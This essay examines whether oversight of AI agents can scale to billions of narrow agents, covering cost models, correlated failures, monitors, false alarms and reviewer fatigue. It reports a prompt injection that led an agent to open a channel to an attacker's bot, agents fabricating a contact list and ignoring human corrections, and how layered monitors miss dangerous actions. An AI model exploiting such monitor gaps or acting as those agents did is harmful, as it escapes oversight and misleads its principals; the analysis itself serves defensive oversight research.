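# Can oversight scale to billions of narrow AI agents?

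## What does it mean to rest safety on auditing many narrow agents?

Overseeing AI agents means keeping software that acts on people's behalf within acceptable bounds. People have to set its goals, watch what it does, and find out what went wrong when it causes harm. Most AI safety research has assumed one powerful system that a single developer can test, correct and, if necessary, withhold. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that the standard methods, from training on human feedback to reading a model's written reasoning, were developed with that kind of system in mind.

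General ability might instead come from a very large number of limited agents that pass work to one another. There would then be no single system to test, so anyone who wanted to keep the whole safe would have to check the agents and the connections between them. The human time, computing and money this required (the oversight burden) would depend on the number of agents.

### What an agent is

Most of the agents that companies now deploy run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model alone only turns input into output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes what must be added to make it an agent. A layer of software called the harness turns the model's output into actions, and further software, the scaffold, gives the model tools,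 memory and access to other services. Together they run a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the outcome becomes input for the next plan. Because the definition depends on this loop rather than on the model, it covers a chess engine, which has no language model, but not a program that sends one prompt to a model and files the answer.

Every agent in a well-run system has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. One design can run as many copies at once, and each copy has its own working context and behaves as a separate agent. A bank that writes one specification for a document checker and starts ten thousand copies therefore has ten thousand agents to account for, all with the same flaws. A fleet is a large population of agents that may interact, whether or not they have the same owner.

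An agent is narrow if it can do only one kind of task, either because it lacks the ability to do anything else or because its operator restricts it. A small model trained only to pull figures out of company accounts, for example, cannot plan a holiday. Another agent may run on a model that could do many things, but its operator allows it only one database and a fixed procedure. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found firms placing such tight limits on agents that deal with customers, giving up some flexibility for more control.

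An attacker may find a way around limits on an agent's permissions, because permissions are software settings. Limits on ability mostly can't be bypassed this way. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security researchers Zenity Labs on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Zenity planted instructions in material that the agent processed, and the agent opened a new chat channel to a bot that the attackers controlled. OpenClaw is a broad assistant, but an agent that is narrow only by permission depends on the same sort of barrier.

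### How general ability could be spread over many agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) contains an early and detailed version of the idea, called Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler starts from what AI systems do, such as translating, recognising images or searching the web, rather than from the picture of an artificial mind, and calls each of these tasks a service. Larger services combine smaller ones, and some providers only coordinate others. The collection becomes general because one of its services is developing new services, so it can produce one when no existing service meets a need.

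Drexler bases this expectation on how AI could speed up AI research. If advances in AI can gradually automate or speed up any human task, they will also speed up AI research, which consists of human tasks. Improvements can then lead to further improvements without any single system that rewrites its own code.

On this account, a "narrow" system has a limited task but can have broad knowledge. In Drexler's example, a translation system might translate better with knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, perhaps deeper than any person's, but each job would still be to turn one text into another. Drexler sees little to gain from modelling such a system as an agent with plans for the wider world.

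Tomašev and colleagues name Drexler as a forerunner and ask what happens if nobody designs the arrangement. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this level of ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

They use a financial analysis report to illustrate how skills combine. Agent A takes the request and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, a specialist in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to work out trends from those figures and the market news. Agent A then assembles the results into a summary. None of the four could have made the report alone. Producing a financial report is a long way from general intelligence, and the hypothesis requires agents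 to combine skills in this way across nearly the whole range of human tasks.

Such a network would form mostly for economic reasons. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses often settle for cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less. Scaffolding that improves an agent in one field also tends to make it worse in others, which produces specialists even when the underlying model is the same. Shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools, make it easier to connect the agents. This argument doesn't rest on measurements, and the outcome could be different if one general model became so cheap that dividing a job cost more than it saved.

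The accounts differ most over planning. In Drexler's account, developers build stable products for particular purposes and can test them at length before release. Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with a network that nobody planned, which might emerge unnoticed because there would be no single system to test. The network's ability might grow gradually, or jump when somebody introduced a better orchestrator, the agent that divides and assigns the work. People could also be part of the network, doing small jobs that agents give them. Tomašev and colleagues state that their framework concerns a future network, not the present one. Whether such a network would be easier or harder to govern than a single powerful system is disputed.

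### Monitoring, attribution and specification

Suppose Agent C reads a column of figures in thousands as millions. The finished financial report then lists a company's revenue at a thousand times its true value, and a client loses money by acting on it.

Monitoring means observing agents while they act, to detect and stop harmful behaviour. A monitor might have compared Agent C's figures with the previous year's accounts and paused the job when revenue rose a thousandfold. But a monitor that checked only how each agent did its own job could easily have passed Agents A and D, because Agent A's summary read well and Agent D's code ran without a fault. An audit compares an agent, or its records, with a standard, before or after the agent acts. An auditor could have tested Agent C on a few hundred filings before anyone relied on it, and might have found the confusion over units. Monitoring would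 still have to catch any problems the audit missed.

Incident attribution means finding which agent, step and principal a harm came from. It depends on logs, the stored records of what each agent did, and on someone who can join them into a trace of the task through all four agents. From Agent A's log alone, the error looks like Agent A's. Reid and colleagues describe several ways attribution can fail. The record may have gaps. Even if it is complete, the decisive step may be hard to identify. Agent C misread the column, but Agent D passed on an absurd trend, and Agent A chose Agent C for the job. In some cases there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Identifying the agent may still not show who is responsible. If Agent C worked through an account that several departments share, its actions can be traced only to that account. Tomašev and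 colleagues call the general difficulty the "problem of many hands".

Four agents are enough to cause trouble in practice. Reid and colleagues retell an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet to look it up. The Sonnet agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them that there was no list. An investigator could fairly blame the o3 agent for inventing the list or the Sonnet agent for creating the file, but the error also depended on a shared file store that did not mark where files had come from.

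Value specification means stating what an agent should pursue and avoid, so that following the statement gives the results people want. Agent C's instruction might have been to extract revenue and net income, Agent D's to analyse the trend, and Agent A's to write a coherent summary. Agents D and A could follow their instructions exactly and still deliver a false number to the client, because nobody wrote down that an unbelievable figure should stop the work. Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how an agent interpreted it while running. This gap exists even with a single agent, but with four, as in this example, Agent A also has to divide the client's purpose into separate instructions that still add up to it.

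### Who can reach the agents

How far anyone can carry out these tasks depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under what they call singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If a bank owns all four agents in the example, it can write all four instructions, keep the logs in one format, test the agents together, and switch off Agent C on the afternoon the bank discovers the error.

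Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Suppose Agent C now belongs to a data company, and both the bank and the data company have signed a platform's terms. The bank sees what Agent C returns but cannot inspect how it works or rewrite its instructions, and the bank's logs stop where the task passes to the data company. If Agent A has sent over a client's confidential papers, the bank cannot call them back and has to go through a slow dispute procedure. The platform can restore some of the bank's lost visibility and control by requiring verifiable identities, signed records and joint tests, if the members agree to them.

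An open environment has no common rules. Agent A might find and use a document reader on the public internet. The bank may not know who operates the reader or what model it runs on, and no authority can oblige the operator to register it or shut it down. Reid and colleagues advise organisations in this position to treat any counterparty as possibly hostile. An organisation can restrict its own agent to a few harmless actions, or it can join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and reputation, though the infrastructure for these standards is still largely immature.

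An organisation's reach shrinks from one setting to the next because its power over an agent comes from owning it or having an agreement with its owner, and both gradually run out. This limit is separate from the number of agents. A bank may struggle to watch a million agents of its own, but it has the authority to stop any of them, which it doesn't have over a stranger's agent. More staff and computing would help the bank watch its own agents but do very little to give it control over anyone else's.

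Organisations can also wrongly assume that they govern every agent in a system. A company may build a help desk for human customers and govern all the agents on it. If a customer then sends an agent to ask the questions, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern and may not know about.

### How many agents there are

A world with billions of AI agents is still hypothetical. The best current estimate, from the market-research firm IDC, is that about 28.6 million agents were active worldwide in 2025. IDC uses the same model to project 2.216 billion for 2030, nearly eighty times as many. A slightly earlier IDC release, *Agent Adoption* (2025), projected more than 1 billion by 2029.

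There are good reasons to treat the 2025 figure as rough. It comes from a forecasting model, not a count, and IDC does not explain how it decides which agents are "active". It covers only business agents, leaving out those that individuals run for themselves. Its largest group is agents inside existing business software, so a small feature in an accounting package may count as much as a system that works across a whole company. The figure is also a year old, and IDC expects the number of agents to grow by 139% annually. There is no settled definition to use instead, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents, does not choose among the competing ones.

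TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026. This is consistent with IDC's larger world total but doesn't confirm it.

IDC also expects each agent to do far more. It estimates 44 billion tasks in 2025, or about four a day for each agent, and forecasts 415 trillion in 2030, or more than 500 a day for each. If anything like that happens, the number of agents will understate how much activity there is to oversee.

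Whether the hardware could run billions of agents is an easier question. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the number of chips from projected 2025–2027 shipments of the memory that limits chip production, then multiplies it by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The article counts an agent as one session running without a break. IDC's estimate uses a different unit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Li and Bye estimate only capacity and leave open whether there will be enough demand to use it.

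The patchwork requires many agents that pass work to one another, and so far few do. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations had plenty of agents but seldom connected them by design. Coding tools were the main exception, because they start helper agents to work on parts of a job in parallel. In customer service, a routing agent might hand the whole query to one specialist, often with only one agent active at a time. The researchers' evidence comes from conversations with selected firms in a fast-changing market. They also noticed that agents working for different people in the same organisation can affect one another through a shared calendar, document or codebase, even without a planned connection.

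## How does the work of oversight grow as agents are added?

When a bank goes from a thousand agents to a million, the work of overseeing them may grow much less than a thousandfold, or much more, depending on what the bank has to check. Some checks test a design that many agents share, some review a single action by one agent, and others examine how one agent's work affects another's.

### What there is to count

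An instance is a running copy of a design, so the bank can add instances of its document checker without adding a design. The number of actions grows in proportion to the number of instances if each agent stays equally busy.

The number of possible pairwise interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Each of N agents could interact with N − 1 others, which makes N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs if each pair is counted once. The four agents that wrote the financial report make six pairs. A thousand agents make 499,500, and a billion make about 5 × 10^17, or half a billion per agent.

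Some harms need three or more agents, so checking pairs is not enough. Each agent is either in a group or out of it, so N agents have 2^N possible groups, and every additional agent doubles the total. Four agents have 16 groups, 11 of them with at least two members. Three hundred agents have more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. For a billion agents, the number of groups has about 301 million digits.

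Nobody could test all of these combinations, but there are fewer distinct ones when many agents are copies of the same design. A fleet of any size built from ten designs has only 55 kinds of pair, including pairs of the same design, and 1,023 possible mixtures of designs. However, the number of copies can matter as well as the mixture. One financial agent that withdraws its client's deposit does no harm, but a million that do so in the same hour could cause a bank run.

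### How many interactions occur

Most possible pairs of agents never interact, and the number that do depends largely on how people connect the agents. An orchestrator with a thousand helpers needs a thousand links. If the helpers could all contact one another directly, there would be 499,500 more.

*Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) tested one coordination system with up to 1,000 agents. Network communication typically grew with n log n, where n is the number of agents, but it grew with n² when all agents interacted. If the n log n pattern held, a billion agents would have only about three times as much communication per agent as a thousand. Coordination took less than 10% of computing time with up to 500 agents. In larger groups, the rounds needed for agents to reach agreement began to take up most of the running time.

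*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports steep growth even in small teams. Across 260 combinations of model, task and team layout, the number of reasoning turns grew roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.724, so doubling a team would multiply its turns by about 3.3. Teams whose members worked separately and only pooled their answers used 58% more turns than a single agent. The increase was 263% when all the agents debated with one another, 285% under an orchestrator, and 515% under an orchestrator with some direct links between the other agents. The orchestrator didn't reduce turns compared with debate because the teams were so small. Three helpers have three links to an orchestrator, the same number as three agents in a debate. The experiments stopped at nine agents, so extrapolating the curve to a thousand would be unreliable.

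Two later papers report similar results. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the amount of text the models processed grew with the square of the number of agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a structured set of links kept coordination overhead down as the number of agents grew.

All four papers measure the effort agents put into working together, not the effort an overseer puts into checking them. But the work of an overseer who wanted to read every message would grow at the same rate. A bank that owns all of its agents can limit the links between them, but nobody has the authority to do that in an open environment.

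### A simple cost model

The main costs fit into one formula:

**yearly cost = D × t + N × a × s × r + E × c**

D is the number of designs, and t is the cost of testing one. N is the number of agents, a is the number of actions each agent takes in a year, s is the share of those actions that someone or something reviews, and r is the cost of one review. E is the number of interactions in use, counted here as links between two agents, and c is the yearly cost of checking one link.

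The prices below are invented to show how the formula behaves. Testing a design costs $100,000 a year. Each agent takes 100,000 actions a year, and the owner reviews 1% of them at ten cents per review. Checking a link costs $10 a year. The fleet has ten designs, and each agent has links to ten other agents.

| Agents | Testing | Reviewing actions | Checking links | Cost per agent | Cost per agent if every pair is linked |
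|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $1,150 | $6,095 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $100 million | $50 million | $151 | about $5 million |
| 1 billion | $1 million | $100 billion | $50 billion | $150 | about $5 billion |

With a thousand agents, testing accounts for most of the cost, and the cost per agent falls as more copies share the testing. By a million agents, testing is a very small share. The cost per agent then stays at about $150, because reviews and links between agents grow in proportion to the number of agents. If every agent interacts with every other, links account for most of the cost from the start, and the cost per agent rises without limit.

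The range over which cost per agent stays level depends on assumptions that may not hold. If the fleet gains a new design for every hundred agents, testing costs $1,000 per agent at any fleet size, far more than reviews and links combined. Agents may also become busier. IDC's forecasts imply about 120 times as many tasks per agent in 2030 as in 2025. If reviews grew in line with tasks, the price of each review would have to fall by more than 99% to stop review costs per agent from rising by the same factor.

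An owner can also review a smaller share of actions. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend setting the level of monitoring by risk, with less for an agent that summarises meeting notes than for one that runs compliance checks on loans. This reduces the work, but some harmful actions will go unreviewed. The formula also leaves out groups of three or more agents and the hours that reviewers spend on false alarms, so it understates the work of watching for harms that only a larger group can produce.

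### Why copies help, and where testing runs out

If the bank tests its document checker on 3,000 randomly chosen filings and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. The result applies to every copy that handles the same sort of filing, whether the bank runs ten or ten million. Correcting the specification once also corrects all the copies.

But this test would almost certainly miss a flaw that appears once in a million actions. A single agent that takes 500 actions a day would make that error about once every five and a half years, while a million copies would make it 500 times a day. A larger fleet therefore needs more thorough testing of each design to keep the daily number of errors down, so the cost of testing a design may rise with fleet size, although the table treats it as fixed.

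The errors may also occur together. If an update makes the checker misread a new form, every copy that receives the form will misread it. Such correlated failures make copies of an agent poor at catching one another's mistakes.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. The first agent handed its work to the second, and ordinary program code scored both. The first agent always ran on the model Mistral Small. The second ran on the same model in 6,000 tasks and on a different one in two further sets of 6,000. The researchers had fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance.

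With two copies of the same model, the first agent failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. When at least one copy failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. Replacing one copy with a model from another company lowered this only to 79.5%.

Part of the overlap could come from the handoff, since bad work by the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But the handoff can't explain all of it, because pairs of copies still overlapped on about 83% of failures in a layout where the agents never saw each other's output. The percentages also depend on how often the agents fail. When the researchers put the much stronger Grok 4.5 first, the overlap was 29%, although the failures were still strongly associated. The 90% figure describes two fairly weak copies on these tasks, and a better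 model could produce a quite different figure.

### How much a crowd of copies is worth

An owner might hope to make up for shared errors by adding more checkers. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, used a standard formula to work out how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

**effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

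Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. Ten agents count as ten independent forecasters if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. For copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answering two-option questions about common misconceptions, ρ was 0.70, so ten copies counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. This effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 from five copies to forty. The formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ, about 1.43 here, so a billion copies would count for little more than ten. In a simulated prediction market, ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone.

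Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80. The test used small models and questions chosen because people often get them wrong, which may have inflated the numbers. The ceiling follows from the formula and would apply to any group with a positive average correlation. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot whether more agents would add independent evidence.

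In the cost model, ten copies checking each action cost ten times as much as one. At a correlation of 0.70, the ten copies are equivalent to fewer than two independent checkers.

### Whether different models fail differently

Mixing models is a partial remedy. In Begin and colleagues' tests, ten agents drawn from different model families had a ρ of 0.40, which made them worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, up from 1.4.

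Larger comparisons also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

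*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found the same in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies had more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from using different models from different companies rather than different models from the same company. Buying from several suppliers is therefore weak protection against correlated failure, and it may become weaker as models improve.

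*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that how alarming these figures are depends on what counts as independence. Kim and colleagues got their 33% by assuming that all the wrong answers are equally tempting. If one of them is a common misunderstanding, even models built separately would often choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by estimating the expected agreement on each question from other models' wrong answers. It compares 38 models in pairs, measuring how differently the two models compose text. Pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of questions, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers in a majority vote than equally capable groups. Choosing models carefully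 can evidently reduce shared errors, but it doesn't come close to removing them.

Sharing an algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even without a sudden failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each member used before. In hiring, for example, an applicant whom the shared algorithm misjudges may be rejected by every employer, while separate, slightly less accurate judgements would have left some chances open.

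### When copies are not quite identical

Two agents on the same model can still differ in their prompts, memories, tools and permissions. When Begin and colleagues used prompts to give ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The rest is hard to remove because, as *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows mathematically, neither adding agents nor varying their prompts can average out an error that every agent inherits from its base model.

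Copies of an agent can grow different over time as they store different memories. Two document checkers may start out the same, but after a year one has stored notes from a shipping company and the other from a hospital. The bank's original test is then a less accurate guide to both.

Tools and permissions mainly affect the consequences of a mistake. A checker that can only read files passes on a wrong figure, while a copy that can also make payments may send money based on it. An approval checkpoint in the agent's harness could stop that payment, but the model would be just as likely to get the figure wrong.

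When copies of a model differ in their prompts, tools, permissions or memories, a test of one copy is weaker evidence about the others, so the number of designs to test rises towards the number of agents. Yet the copies can still fail together because they share a model. An owner could limit the work by testing the model thoroughly once and giving each new combination of prompt, tools and permissions a shorter test. That would work best where few combinations are allowed and memories are regularly cleared.

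### From reading to acting

The harm from a missed error also depends on what agents can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Stein used a language model to sort them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent. Human experts agreed with 81% of these labels.

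Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Among tools published by registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a computer. These tools also make an agent less narrow, because a browser gives access to far more than a connection to one database does.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match downloads to about a fifth of the servers that supply the tools, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. The figures leave out private tools and many that run remotely, and may mostly reflect developers trying tools out. About 90% of the downloads were for software and IT work, so they are good evidence of a shift towards acting in that field, but much weaker evidence about hospitals or banks.

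Overseeing agents takes more work when they can act instead of only producing text. Owners have reason to review a larger share of actions when a mistake can delete a database and not only produce a bad summary. There are also more interactions to check, because agents that can edit shared files affect one another through those files.

Most of the action tools support work of moderate consequence, such as administering computer systems, but finance is an exception. Stein counted 47 servers with tools for making payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Some of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse, so reviewing a payment after it is made may be too late.

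## Can monitoring keep up, and what does it cost?

With only a few agents, a person could check every payment before it goes out. In a large fleet, people can review very little of what the agents do, so software has to review nearly all of it.

### From a recorded action to an intervention

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system of this kind. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a series of automatic checks makes most of those decisions.

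Suppose the agent proposes to delete some files. The system adds the command to a record of the session and checks it against fixed rules. These rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project's own folder, which the user can easily review later. A deletion elsewhere goes to a language model, which answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If this quick check blocks the command, the same model considers it again, reasoning step by step. If it blocks the command again, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and usually tries another way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system brings in a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

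The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, since a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous. Another check runs whenever the agent hands part of the job to a helper agent. In the helper's session, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's, so a task the user never asked for would appear authorised if the system checked only the helper's actions.

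A monitor that reads the records afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, but damage can happen before the monitor catches it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. An agent that takes 100 actions a day takes about eight in two hours, and a million copies take about eight million.

Recording costs money too. Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank whose agents sign up new clients, and argue that keeping a record of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractically expensive. They advise firms to record less and choose the level of detail carefully. However, a monitor can check only what is recorded.

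### What the automatic checks cost

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced software that checks conversations with the company's Claude models for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. The first version added 23.7% to computing costs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new version adds about 1%.

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A probe screens every exchange, and only the exchanges it flags go on to a more powerful check. The probe is a small calculation on numbers the model already produces while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model. A false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can set a low threshold for flagging.

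The second stage can then be thorough. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new version, reports that a classifier reading a question and its answer together was harder to fool than two reading them separately. It also needed more computing, and running it on every exchange would have raised costs by half. In a month of real use, the two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

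The 1% figure comes from filtering conversations for a few kinds of dangerous content, which is easier than judging whatever an agent might do in a bank. A probe also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a bank renting the model over the internet doesn't have, so the cheapest kind of check is mainly available to whoever runs the model.

An owner without access can pay for a second model to read each action. *StepShield* (2026) priced this at $0.0003 a step with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Fixed rules, which are free to run, settled 74.2% of steps without the model. The share of steps that needed the model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9% when the proportion of rogue agents rose from 1% to 20%.

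In the cost model above, the owner paid ten cents each to review 1% of an agent's 100,000 yearly actions, or $100 per agent a year. At *StepShield*'s price, checking every action would cost $30, or about $8 if the fixed rules ran first. A stronger checking model would cost more, but automatic checks are cheap enough to run on a whole fleet.

### False alarms

Paying people to review the alarms costs much more. If a million agents each take 100 actions a day, and one action in a million is harmful, the fleet takes 100 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day. At five minutes an alarm, reviewing them would take about 8,340 hours a day, or about 1,040 reviewers on eight-hour shifts.

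Harm is so rare that only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the monitor seems very accurate for each agent, with one false alarm every ten days. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, reviewers would cost about $417,000 a day. Checking all 100 million actions with *StepShield*'s model would cost $30,000.

A second automatic check can remove most of this work. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the true ones, about 1,100 alarms remain, which eleven reviewers can handle. This assumes the two checks' errors are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of the false alarms come from something that triggers both checks, such as a legitimate supplier with an odd payment pattern. If the second check clears none of these and 99% of the rest, the owner needs 115 reviewers.

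| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99 | 100,000 | 1,043 |
| Two checks, unrelated errors | 99 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Two checks, shared errors on a tenth of false alarms | 99 | 10,900 | 115 |
| A billion agents, two checks, unrelated errors | 99,000 | 1 million | 11,400 |

With a billion agents, reviewing the true alarms alone would occupy about 1,030 people, and a better monitor could not reduce that number. To reduce it, agents would have to cause harm less often, or people would have to review only some of the real cases.

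Shared errors also let more harm through. If an owner ran the second check on everything, including what the first one passed, it might also catch 99% of harmful actions. If the two checks' errors were unrelated, the share of harmful actions getting through would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But if the second check missed nine out of ten of the harmful actions the first one missed, the share would fall only to 9 in 1,000. Checks built on copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, because Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies often fail together.

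Anthropic's auto mode uses a quick check and then a second look, both run by the same model with almost the same instructions. On 10,000 real commands from the company's own staff, the quick check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the second look also released some dangerous actions that the quick check had stopped, which raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

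At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, monitoring would block 400,000 harmless actions a day in the example fleet, and reviewing them would take more than 4,000 people. Anthropic avoids this review by returning the refusal to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads only to another attempt by the agent.

An owner often has to set a monitor's alarm threshold based on the number of reviewers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity determines the false-positive rate a monitor can have. Ten people can handle 960 alarms a day, which in this fleet allows one false alarm for roughly every 100,000 actions. Some monitors cannot achieve a rate that low. If a monitor gives its highest score to one harmless record in a thousand, any threshold that flags anything will have a false-positive rate of at least 0.1%.

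### What random audits catch

An owner can also pick actions at random and examine them, whether or not a monitor has flagged them. If the owner audits a share p of all actions, each harmful action escapes with probability 1 − p. An agent that commits m of them escapes every time with probability (1 − p)^m, so:

**chance of catching the agent = 1 − (1 − p)^m**

If the auditor recognises harm on seeing it, auditing 1% of actions has a 95% chance of catching an agent that commits 300 harmful actions, but only a 1% chance of catching one that commits a single harmful action. Even the frequent offender commits 100 harmful actions on average before one is audited.

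Now suppose that 300 agents each take one harmful action. The audit still has a 95% chance of catching at least one of these actions, and on average it will catch three. But each will look like an isolated mistake by an agent with a clean record, and the other 297 agents will keep operating undetected. If all 300 are copies of one design, a single correction may fix them all. If they have different designs and owners, correcting the agents that were caught won't correct the others, and the audit will have missed the larger problem.

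Random audits also make poor use of people. Auditing 1% of the example fleet's actions by hand would take more than 10,000 reviewers. Reviewing all the alarms from the single monitor would take 1,040 people, who would see 99 harmful actions a day. If the same people reviewed randomly chosen actions instead, they would see about one harmful action every ten days. A small random audit is still worthwhile, because it can reveal kinds of harm the monitor never flags and gives the owner some idea of how much the monitor misses.

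### What people catch

With only one automatic check, each reviewer in the example would look at 96 alarms a day and see a real one about once every ten working days. People are bad at watching for rare problems among so many false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who reviewed commands themselves approved 97% of them. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped paying attention.

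Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

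Only six testers caught a command that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted everyone. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people working on their own code might have taken more care, but the gap between the testers and auto mode is very large. If the reviewers in the fleet example were no better than these testers, they would act on about 13 of the 99 true alarms.

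Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole piece of work, a higher rate than for individual commands. Plans come up less often than commands and contain more to disagree with, which may explain much of the difference. The difference still gives some reason to ask people fewer, larger questions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) similarly treats oversight of agents as allocating human attention instead of issuing commands. A good second check saves labour and also gives reviewers more reason to stay alert, because about one alarm in eleven would be real and each reviewer would see eight or nine real cases a day.

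In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect the problem to older research on automation. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially when they see it before forming their own view. Over time they also lose skills they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the better an automated system works, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and building pauses into the software. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, but the testers' falling catch rate fits its argument.

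Cybersecurity analysts already face this workload. Srikumar and Nguyen report that they receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Some alarms about agents will also need a specialist. For example, when a monitor flags a bank's agent for rejecting a new client, the reviewer has to decide whether the rejection was defensible or discriminatory, which may take much longer than five minutes.

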